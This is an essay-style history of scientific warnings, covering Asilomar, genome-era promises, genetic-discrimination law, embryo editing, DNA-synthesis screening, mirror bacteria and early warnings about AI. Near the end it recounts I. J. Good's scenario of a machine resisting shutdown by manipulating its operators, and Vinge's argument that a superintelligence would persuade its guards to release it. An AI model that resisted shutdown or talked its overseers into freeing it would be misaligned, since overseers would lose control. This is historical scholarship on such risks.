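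Berg and Singer also noted that scientists in 1975 expected useful products soon, and that these took longer than anticipated. The delay had little effect on the safety debate. Researchers did large numbers of recombinant DNA experiments while the medicines were delayed, so evidence about the hazard kept accumulating.

### Asilomar at fifty

In February 2025, about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for four days to discuss the future of biotechnology, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The historian Luis Campos and the engineer Drew Endy organised the meeting. People now invoke the 1975 Asilomar conference when discussing gene editing and artificial intelligence, and Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* describes how each new technology prompts talk of "another Asilomar moment".

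Several critics attacked scientific self-governance itself. *Taking responsibility*, an article for the anniversary, argues that it secured public acquiescence and scientific autonomy for a while but eventually produced distrust. An open statement from civil society groups, published in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), rejected self-regulation and called some technologies "existential threats" to humanity. Scientists had largely settled the K-12 question half a century earlier, but critics were still warning of catastrophe from other technologies.

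The historian Charles Weiner objected that the 1975 meeting had dealt with "the means, not the ends", leaving out human genetic intervention and the possible abuse of research (quoted in GMWatch, 2025). Berg and Singer replied to this kind of criticism in 1995, saying that the omission was deliberate because time was short and such applications were speculative. That was a defensible choice for a four-day meeting on laboratory safety, but it means we can learn little from Asilomar's success about the subjects it excluded, such as deliberately engineered pathogens.

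The participants in 2025 were also less confident than those of 1975. A member of the MIT Media Lab's *On Trust* recalled excitement at the chance to shape the next fifty years, amid an atmosphere of "looming crisis, anxiety, and even fear". Naomi Kosmehl, one of fifty younger invited participants, was more critical. In *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"* (2025), she summed up the mood as "Move fast, don't ask questions".

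### The promises of June 2000

By the 1980s public debate was moving from escaped microbes to the alteration of people. The President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine published a report on the subject, *Splicing Life*, in 1982. The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort to read all three billion letters of human DNA, began in 1990 and made the subject more pressing.

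On 26 June 2000 President Clinton announced a first draft of the human genome sequence at the White House. Francis Collins, who led the public project, and Craig Venter, whose company Celera had raced against it, joined him. Clinton said the genome would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most diseases, and that it was conceivable that the grandchildren of people then alive would know cancer only as a constellation. Collins expected genetic diagnosis of diseases within ten years and the first treatments perhaps five years later.

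The share boom was already over. Genomics companies planned to sell access to their data and to patent useful genes, and Celera had raised more than $900 million from investors around the start of March. On 14 March Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, said that raw data on the human genome should be freely available. Celera's shares fell by about a fifth that day, and by 2002 they were more than 90% below their peak. The Nasdaq was beginning to collapse at the time, so the statement was not the only cause of the fall. Investors also came to see that identifying genes would not quickly lead to drugs.

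The medical predictions did badly at their first deadline. In 2010 Nina Paynter and her colleagues in Boston tested whether a score combining 101 genetic variants linked to heart disease predicted illness in more than 19,000 women over about twelve years. The score added nothing useful to the standard risk factors, though asking about family history did help. Collins conceded that year that the effects on clinical medicine had been modest.

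Common diseases turned out to involve very many variants, each with a tiny effect, so a short list of variants could not predict them. Some medicines did arrive. Human Genome Sciences, one of the companies from the boom, won approval for the lupus drug Benlysta in 2011. In 2023 British and American regulators approved Casgevy, which treats sickle cell disease by editing a patient's own blood-forming cells at a site that genome-wide studies had helped to identify. Casgevy was a large benefit to people with the disease, but it came eight years after the date Collins had suggested for the first treatments.

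### A law before the cases

Watson, who had dismissed the fears about recombinant DNA, was the first head of the NIH's genome office. In 1988 he announced that the genome project would spend part of its budget studying its social consequences. This led to the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications programme, and Congress later required the NIH to give the programme at least 5% of the project's money.

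Some observers complained that the programme kept bioethicists busy without influencing policy, and that its researchers depended on the project they were supposed to scrutinise. But in 1995 its working group helped draw up recommendations that health insurers should not use genetic information to refuse people or set their premiums. Congress applied part of this idea to group health plans in 1996. By then, Representative Louise Slaughter had introduced a broader bill.

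That bill took thirteen years to pass. Business groups and insurers argued that the problem was mostly hypothetical and that a law would encourage lawsuits. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act passed the Senate 95 to 0 and the House 414 to 1 in 2008, and President George W. Bush signed it that May. Kennedy, whose recombinant DNA bill had failed thirty years earlier, was among its main supporters.

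The Act bars health insurers from using genetic information, including family medical history, to decide coverage or prices. Employers with at least fifteen workers may not use such information in hiring, firing or promotion, and with a few exceptions they may not ask for it. The Act does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, and it does not protect people who already have symptoms of a disease.

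Congress had little evidence that genetic discrimination was common. Around 2000, Mark Hall and Stephen Rich interviewed insurers, agents and regulators and found almost no well-documented cases of health insurers using the results of predictive genetic tests. In the clearest workplace case, the Burlington Northern Santa Fe railway secretly tested workers with wrist injuries for a genetic trait. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued in 2001, and the company settled for $2.2 million.

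After the Act took effect, the commission received a few hundred complaints under it each year, out of 60,000 to 100,000 complaints of all kinds. Many were about employers who had asked for a family medical history. The best-known trial, in 2015, involved a Georgia warehouse that took cheek swabs from two workers to find out who was leaving faeces on the premises. Neither man matched, and a jury awarded them $2.25 million, which the judge later reduced. The warehouse had clearly breached the Act, but nobody had lost a job because of a predicted disease.

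Cases may be few because the law deterred employers, or because employers never had much reason to look at genes, which predict most diseases poorly. Victims may also not know why an employer rejected them. Cases were already rare before 2008, which suggests that deterrence is not the whole explanation.

Discrimination seems to have been most common where genes predict disease well. In 2009 Yvonne Bombard and her colleagues reported a survey of 233 Canadians at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disorder caused by a single gene. About 40% said they had experienced discrimination, most often from insurers and more often because of family history than a test result. These were self-reports from a country with public health insurance, so they indicate a real problem but don't measure how large it would have been in the United States.

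The fall in genomics shares had no visible effect on the bill, because genetic discrimination could happen whether or not the promised cures arrived. A test that predicts an untreatable illness is of little use to a patient but may still interest an insurer, so slow medical progress arguably made the worry more reasonable. Legislators could also specify exactly whom to restrict and what to forbid. Congress left out life insurance, which remains the subject of a narrower dispute. In 2020 Florida became the first state to bar life insurers from using genetic test results.

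### Edited children

The fear of designed children is older than the genome project. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that Berg corresponded with the bioethicist Leon Kass about human genetic engineering in the early 1970s. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that nobody should even consider heritable genetic changes without proof of medical benefit and complete safety, and they doubted that such changes would be useful. The question had little urgency for years because no available technique could precisely alter a chosen gene in a human embryo.

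CRISPR, which uses a guide molecule to direct a cutting enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA, changed that after 2012. In 2015 Berg joined David Baltimore, another organiser of the 1975 meeting, in urging scientists not to attempt heritable editing in patients. An international summit that December called it irresponsible to proceed until the safety questions were answered and there was broad agreement in society. In that year's budget law, Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

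In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to disable *CCR5*, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Their father had HIV, but doctors already had established ways to prevent him from passing it on. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation known to give resistance, and some of the girls' cells appeared to have escaped editing, so it was unclear whether they had any protection. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. A third edited child had been born by then.

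Baltimore called the episode a failure of self-regulation by scientists. When Berg's committee called for a pause in 1974, it was addressing a small community of laboratories that depended on public grants and wanted permission to resume. By 2018 the tools were cheap and widely available, and one researcher could gain fame by going first. In March 2019 Berg joined seventeen other scientists and ethicists in calling for a global moratorium on heritable editing.

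Investors entered the field in 2025. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced that autumn that it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe enough to prevent disease. Manhattan Genomics, a New York company whose co-founder Cathy Tie had briefly been married to He Jiankui, had the same goal. Other companies were already selling tests that score IVF embryos for disease risk and, in some cases, predicted intelligence, so that parents can choose among them. Parents can select only from the embryos they have, and the forecasts for complex traits are weak, but these tests made part of what people had long feared commercially available without any editing.

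In May 2025 three organisations representing scientists and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Researchers can use the time to measure faults in edited embryos, and some have found that cutting the DNA can make an embryo lose large parts of a chromosome. But whether an edit is safe over a person's lifetime, and for that person's descendants, will become clear only if somebody creates children with the edit and doctors follow them for decades. Researchers cannot settle that question as Martin and Rowe did theirs, by exposing mice to the worst case and checking their blood.

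## Synthetic biology: safeguards that outlasted the investors

By 2000 biologists could routinely move genes between organisms, but the results were hard to predict, and a gene that worked well in one cell might do nothing in another. The founders of synthetic biology wanted to make the results more predictable by designing organisms from standard parts, as engineers design circuits. Companies were starting to sell them DNA made to order from a typed sequence. The new field came with a warning about deliberate misuse, which the 1975 Asilomar meeting had left off its agenda. If biology became easy to engineer, small groups with little training might be able to make dangerous organisms.

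### Making biology easy

The founders defined a part as a stretch of DNA with a known function, such as switching on a gene. They planned for researchers to describe each part in an open catalogue, so that others could combine parts into larger systems without understanding everything inside each one. Since the mid-2000s, undergraduates have tried this every year in iGEM, a competition in which teams build biological systems and run them in living cells.

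Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, call the expected result "de-skilling" and trace the warning to the field's own leaders. While he was seeking money and political support, the engineer Drew Endy argued that probably nobody would be able to control who had the tools. Rob Carlson, another early advocate, called the spread of skills "inevitable". In 2009 Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye, political scientists working for an American synthetic biology centre, described the field as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". They considered tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by doing something and cannot fully write down, one of the main barriers to making biological weapons.

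The same three critics described the resulting bind in a companion article, *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*. Outsiders cannot easily use the technology if it still depends on hands-on skill, so the threat grows if biology really does become engineering, as synthetic biologists were promising funders. They therefore could not play down the threat without also playing down their promise. Brown's claim that risk and opportunity inflate each other fits this field much better than it fits nanotechnology.

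### From a synthetic virus to "prudent vigilance"

In 2002 Eckard Wimmer and two colleagues in New York State announced that they had made working poliovirus from published sequence data and short pieces of DNA that anyone could buy. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), virologists had little reason to be surprised, because researchers had shown two decades earlier that a DNA copy of the virus's genome was infectious. The new part was that Wimmer's team had started without any virus. Wimmer told *The New York Times* that the work was a warning about what terrorists could do.

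Congress made it a crime in 2004 to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission. That year the Harvard geneticist George Church proposed that companies screen every DNA order and that a central office investigate suspicious ones.

Some participants at the field's second international conference, held in Berkeley in May 2006, took up the idea and proposed that companies check orders and report suspicious ones to law enforcement. More than thirty civil society groups, including the ETC Group, responded with an open letter asking the scientists to withdraw their plans for self-governance. The groups objected that people with careers and companies at stake should not write their own rules. They also thought the scientists were concentrating on terrorism and neglecting questions such as who would own engineered organisms.

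The conference never voted on the proposal. A month later, a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short fragment of smallpox DNA, designed to be harmless, and had it delivered to a house in London. Epstein and colleagues think the companies probably took the story as a warning about their reputations. That summer seven of them formed a consortium to agree on common checks. The civil society groups had wanted governments to take over oversight of the field from scientists, but the companies did most of it for the next few years.

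Alarm returned in May 2010, when Craig Venter, whose company Celera had raced to sequence the human genome, announced that his institute had made the entire genome of a bacterium, just over a million letters long. His team put it into a cell of a related species, which then grew and divided under the new genome's control. Newspapers discussed the creation of life. The team had copied the genome from nature with few changes, so the work showed that people could manufacture a very long piece of DNA but was much weaker evidence that they could design an organism.

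President Obama asked his bioethics commission to study the subject. In *New Directions*, published that December, the commission recommended "prudent vigilance", meaning that research should continue while the government kept reassessing the risks. It saw no need for a moratorium or new laws specific to the field. More than fifty groups protested that this left the industry to regulate itself. The commission had a reasonable case, since nobody could yet say which experiments a new law should forbid. But it did not specify what finding would justify tighter control, so it is hard to judge whether the government was vigilant.

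### The skill that a sequence leaves out

Jefferson and colleagues at King's College London had spent years attending meetings on synthetic biology and biosecurity. They identified five "myths" in these discussions, including that the field was already making biology easy for terrorists and that terrorists wanted to cause mass casualties with biological weapons. They meant that policymakers were treating speculation about the future as a description of the present, not that the claims were simply false or that there was no threat.

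Their main objection was that a DNA sequence doesn't give a researcher the skill to use it. The sequence specifies what molecule to make, but not how to keep cells healthy or why an experiment that worked one day failed the next. Some of this know-how is unwritten only because nobody has bothered to record it. Some is manual skill, and some is spread across a team whose members know different things.

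The iGEM competition was supposed to show that beginners could engineer biology, so it is a useful test of that claim. One student, who had planned to combine computer modelling with laboratory work, gave up on the laboratory after a few weeks because there was no time to learn the basics. An ethnographer who followed two teams in 2009 saw experiments fail repeatedly and found that many parts in the catalogue did not work reliably. Laboratories often could not repeat each other's results. A determined group could take longer than these short student projects did, but a secret group of amateurs would not have professors to help them, as the students did.

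Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied the American and Soviet weapons programmes, also concluded that skills and organisation were important barriers to the spread of biological weapons, even for people with access to materials and information. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and scientifically trained members, yet its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s failed. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground used sarin, a chemical weapon.

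This evidence is a strong reason to doubt that synthetic biology had put such weapons within almost anyone's reach, or was about to. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that wider access would be dangerous. Participants at a 2014 workshop held by the critics compared biology with aeronautics, where standard parts have not enabled the public to build airliners. The comparison is fair for novices, but standard parts did greatly increase the number of companies and countries that could build aircraft.

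Biosecurity researchers similarly reply that the relevant group may be trained biologists, who are numerous, and that more of them can do difficult work as methods improve. In 2018 a Canadian team described how it had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Experts had considered this infeasible, and Epstein and colleagues judge that many molecular biologists could now do it. The need for skill also does not stop people who already have it. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist in the government's biodefence programme.

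### Whether AI supplies the missing skill

An AI model can answer a beginner's questions and suggest why an experiment failed, which is part of what a supervisor does. In 2025 the nonprofit SecureBio and its collaborators published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical laboratory questions whose answers are hard to find online. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions matched to their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. Some tacit knowledge may be unwritten only because nobody bothered to write it down, and these models appear to have picked up a good deal of it.

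*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested whether people can make use of that knowledge by giving novices biology problems to solve at a computer, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, so novices who had AI still got more than four in five answers wrong. The headline gain of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times. The largest difference was on a coding task, where the average score was 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without. On a long-form virology test, the two groups did about equally well.

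Computer problems cannot settle whether AI helps people do hands-on laboratory work. That takes a laboratory trial, such as the one in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they held 39 four-hour sessions on five laboratory tasks that together stand in for a longer procedure. Because the comparison group could search the internet, the design isolates what AI adds to ordinary searching. The results apply only to novices using models from mid-2025, so they do not show how much the same help would add for someone with a biology degree.

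Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues against waiting for such evidence to become conclusive. Scientists have already used AI to produce new viruses, and Guerra wants several layers of defence in place before anyone demonstrates a weapon. However, no result could count against this argument, so it could justify almost any precaution. It is most persuasive for cheap measures that would be useful anyway.

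### The money leaves

Investors had believed the same forecast as the people who feared it. They expected companies to design microbes on demand and replace chemical plants with vats of cells, and in 2021 they paid share prices based on that expectation.

Zymergen, a Californian company that used robots and machine learning to engineer microbes, sold shares at $31 in April 2021 and raised about $500 million. In August it announced that it expected no product revenue that year and very little in 2022. Customers had struggled to use its first product, a transparent film for electronic screens. The shares fell by about three-quarters in a day. A rival, Ginkgo Bioworks, agreed in 2022 to buy Zymergen for stock worth about $300 million, roughly a tenth of its value when it went public. Zymergen filed for bankruptcy in October 2023.

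Amyris was older and had a real scientific success. Its founders had engineered yeast to make the precursor of a malaria drug, which by one well-known estimate took 150 person-years. The company then tried biofuels and later cosmetics. Its shares fell from above $20 in early 2021 to below $1 by the summer of 2023, and it filed for bankruptcy that August.

Ginkgo, which engineered cells for other companies, went public in September 2021 in a deal that valued it at $15 billion. Much of its revenue over the next year came from Covid testing, which then dried up. By August 2024 the share price was so low that the company merged every forty shares into one. Its revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was $20 million, 48% less than a year earlier, according to *Ginkgo Bioworks Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (Ryder, 2026).

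Rising interest rates hurt most young technology companies in 2022, so the science does not explain all of these losses. Still, firms with hundreds of specialists and expensive robots had found cells hard to engineer profitably, which supports the critics who doubted that amateurs could easily engineer them. The bust is weaker evidence about the danger itself, because an attacker, unlike a company, does not have to make something that works every time, produce it in bulk or sell it at a price customers will pay.

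Ginkgo now focuses on contract research, software and autonomous laboratories, in which robots carry out experiments. If these laboratories sell, some of the skill that the critics described will shift from people to machines. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists automated laboratories among the developments that add to the risk.

### How companies check DNA orders

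Gene-synthesis screening happens before a company makes the DNA a customer has ordered. The company's software compares each order, and the proteins it could encode, with databases of known organisms. In 2010 the American government recommended a method called best match, in which the software flags an order if part of it resembles a regulated pathogen or toxin more closely than anything else. An expert then examines the flagged order, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The company also checks who the customer is and, for a worrying sequence, why they want it. It can refuse the order or report it to the authorities, and it keeps records for eight years.

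Expert review is expensive, and the price of DNA was falling. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed to save money by checking orders automatically, with no human analysis, against a list of worrying sequences that they would keep updating. Critics replied that many firms were already doing better, and the proposal had failed by September. In November the two companies joined three others to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol kept expert review. Companies voluntarily accepted the more expensive method partly because they feared both a scandal and a badly written law.

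The American guidance of October 2010 was also voluntary. It covered the long double-stranded DNA from which a gene can be built, but not shorter single strands. Some companies complained that its standards were lower than their own. According to a study that Epstein and colleagues cite, compliance was widespread by 2015, though Mehta and Hopkins report that smaller suppliers were still inconsistent in 2024.

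Screening survived the slump in synthetic biology shares because most buyers of synthetic DNA are drug companies, universities and contract laboratories, which need it whether or not anyone succeeds in making biology predictable. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and eighteen from 2022 to early 2026. The count includes letters, reports and bills that went nowhere, but it shows that official interest rose as investors left.

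The pandemic had made biosecurity a familiar subject, and AI provided a new reason to act. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, carried out part of President Biden's executive order on AI. It required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened orders. The warning about small groups was now tied to AI and its politics. President Trump withdrew the AI order in January 2025, which left the framework's standing in doubt. That May he signed an order giving officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

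### The rules in late 2026

The replacement took 18 months. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) released a letter noting that more than 400 days had passed and asking whether a new framework existed. The same month, an open letter called for compulsory screening. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of DNA manufacturers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organise it (*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

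The White House published its new national policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, sets out the main terms:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers.
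- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), check their customers and report flagged orders.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, where the government had previously relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances.
- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
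- Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's breach can count against a whole institution.

In December 2006, a federal advisory board recommended that the government tie research money to the use of compliant suppliers. The policy that turns this idea into an enforceable rule takes full effect in October 2027, almost 21 years later.

The federal screening policy still does not cover private buyers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that federally funded customers make up roughly three-quarters of the American market, which gives most suppliers a strong reason to comply. But a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A later president could also revise the policy. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening to private buyers,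 but neither has become law.

Specialists welcomed the change but listed its gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Endy as calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, while doubting that NIST will have the money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about orders below the 50-nucleotide limit, especially when a buyer divides them among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who welcomed the voluntary guidance in 2010 and opposed stricter oversight, now calls screening necessary but only one measure among many. She points out that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in laboratories.

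In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often missed them. Software makers then issued updates, and the updated software caught most of the redesigned versions. Mehta and Hopkins warn that list-based screening may quickly become obsolete, so NIST will have to keep updating its tests.

Other governments are further behind. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission has proposed compulsory screening, backed by fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. China has no national rule, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the industry consortium. By 2030, Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic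 tests (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

### Mirror life

In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists published a new warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth uses mainly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems and predators recognise their targets largely by shape, so the scientists feared such a bacterium could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. They recommended that nobody create one unless strong evidence emerges that it would be safe.

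The warning about mirror bacteria resembles the one about grey goo, because both describe something that copies itself and that other organisms cannot digest. Richard Jones had objected that a nanomachine would have to be better adapted to the Earth than life is. That objection is weaker here, because a mirror bacterium would start with a mirror-image version of life's own machinery. Sceptics can still argue that it would starve, since much of the food around it would have the wrong handedness. The scientists who raised the alarm concluded that it could probably find enough to live on, but nobody can test that directly without making the organism.

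The people giving the warning were also better placed than Drexler had been. They included leading synthetic biologists, and some had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal. One of the 38, John Glass, had helped to make Venter's synthetic genome. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone" agrees with that judgement. *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in the French national research agency's CNRS Le journal, reports that the international scientific community quickly took up the subject.

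Scientists disagree mostly about where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules could make useful medicines and are harmless by themselves, but research on them produces some of the knowledge needed to build a mirror cell. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want to ban the research or restrict it heavily.

*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in the next ten to thirty years, so the forecast would not be overdue until the mid-2050s. The present agreement requires little sacrifice, because no company sells mirror organisms and no laboratory can yet make one. Abandoning a medicine to avoid the last steps toward making one would be a much greater sacrifice.

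## What earlier slumps in AI did to warnings about AI

Mathematicians warned about intelligent machines years before anyone could build one, as scientists did with mirror bacteria. In 1951, when only a handful of computers existed, Alan Turing said that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. AI research then went through two slumps, one in the 1970s and one after 1987. By the 1990s few people in the field were discussing the danger, though the slumps may not have been the reason.

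### Three early warnings

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine could be dangerous without being cleverer than people, because it might act faster than they could understand what it was doing. He pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

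Speed mattered to Wiener because people might give a machine the wrong purpose and find out too late. A bottle factory programmed for maximum production could bankrupt its owner by making more bottles than it could sell. A learning machine that controlled nuclear weapons would have to train on war games, because there would be too few real nuclear wars to learn from. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might follow them to a win that destroyed the nation. Wiener wrote that people therefore had to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

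Wiener gave no dates for his warnings, and he declined to predict when machines would play master-level chess, though friends of his expected it within 10 to 25 years. Most of his argument depends only on people relying on fast machines, so slow progress towards human-level intelligence does little to weaken it. But he also thought that machines would come closer to dominating people as they grew more capable, and that claim did depend on progress.

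I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who quote the passage often leave out this condition.

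The argument assumes that each improvement makes the next one easier, or at least not much harder. If the difficulty rises faster than the machines' ability, the intelligence explosion stops. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) also made a promise, opening with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

The third warner, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, wrote ELIZA in the 1960s, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. People confided in it and some psychiatrists wanted to automate therapy, which disturbed him. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not do work that requires compassion or wisdom, such as judging criminal cases, even if they became able to. He also worried that institutions depended on programs nobody fully understood. Most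 of this was a moral warning rather than a catastrophic one, and it did not depend on further progress in AI, since ELIZA had been enough to prompt it.

Good's was therefore the only one of the three warnings that depended mainly on a large advance in AI, and he was also the one who gave dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which put it between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted the intelligence explosion itself for 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000, and in 1970 he predicted one around 1994, give or take ten years. All of these dates passed without such a machine. His conditional claim, that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an explosion, did not depend on the dates.

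### How deep the slumps were

Muehlhauser (2016) studied past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy to see whether the field's record of hype should make people doubt current predictions. He found that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers have often exaggerated how much hype there was.

Some AI researchers did make overly optimistic predictions. In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The best-known quotation of the period is doubtful, however. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky of MIT expected a machine with the intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying this. The article also got Turing's first name wrong and described a Stanford robot as fit to explore the moon, although it could barely travel along a straight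 corridor.

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence of what experts thought. About 27% expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50 years. So even before the first slump, nearly three-quarters did not expect such machines within 20 years.

Funding cuts began with machine translation. In 1966 an American advisory committee found no immediate prospect of translating general scientific text by computer, and the government cancelled its funding. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI methods worked on small problems but failed on realistic ones, where the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. The British government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. In the United States,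 Congress required the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to concentrate on military needs. DARPA cancelled a speech recognition contract with Carnegie Mellon University that was worth about $3 million a year.

These cuts hurt particular laboratories, but their effect on total funding is less clear. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, called the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes" and thought that the promise of applications had kept overall funding up. Muehlhauser did not collect funding figures, so his study cannot show whether total funding fell.

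The second slump followed a larger commercial boom, this one in expert systems, which were programs that applied rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. One configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. According to the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

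Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, specialised computers that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The market for these machines, worth roughly half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987 because cheaper general-purpose workstations could run the same software. Customers also found the programs expensive to maintain and unreliable in unusual cases. By the end of 1993, according to HP Newquist's history of the industry, more than 300 AI companies had closed, gone bankrupt or been acquired.

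At a panel in 1984, before the slump, Drew McDermott warned that inflated expectations might end in disaster, which he called an "AI Winter". Muehlhauser concluded that the hype of the 1980s was mostly about useful, narrow programs, with little expectation of human-level machines. The collapse of the market for those programs therefore had almost no bearing on Good's warning.

### Whether the warners fell silent

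The slumps did not silence Wiener or Weizenbaum. Wiener died in 1964, before either slump. Weizenbaum published his book three years after Lighthill's 1973 report and remained a critic until his death in 2008.

Good also continued to write about the danger. In 1970 he proposed an association to study ultraintelligent machines and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He explained that switching off the power might not work, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. Nobody set up the association, but in 1982 he was still writing about how to design an ethical machine. Barrat found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" in his famous opening sentence should now read "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping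 the machines.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, 2012) includes a timeline of new ideas about catastrophic risk from AI. It has four entries between 1950 and 1973 and five between 1974 and 1993, so new ideas kept appearing. The timeline is a rough measure because it doesn't record how often people repeated the ideas, and it omits Wiener and Weizenbaum. Several of the entries are novels.

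The timeline better supports the other explanation, that few people had ever warned about AI. The scientists who expected human-level machines soonest wrote little about the danger, and people were already dismissing it as far off before the slumps. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, considered what people would do if machines became smarter than them and started to take over. He thought that problem was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose.

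The slumps had a clearer effect on AI researchers. Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. The collection of forecasts he examined includes only three from 1971 to 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Older researchers taught younger ones not to overclaim, and after the second slump many researchers called their work machine learning or knowledge-based systems to avoid the name AI.

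Some researchers still warned about AI. In 1984 Minsky warned that a slight accident of design could lead powerful machines to put their own goals ahead of people's. Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines threatened human existence, though he thought humanity had little choice except to build them. But experts who did not discuss general intelligence had no reason to examine an argument about what it would do, so the slumps deprived the warnings of their most qualified critics as well as possible supporters.

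### The warning moves outside the field

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist at San Diego State University, brought the warning to a new audience in 1993 with *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He wrote that Good had understood the runaway process but "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He also expected attempts to confine it to fail, because a machine that thought a million times faster than its guards would have years of subjective time to devise helpful-sounding advice that led to its release.

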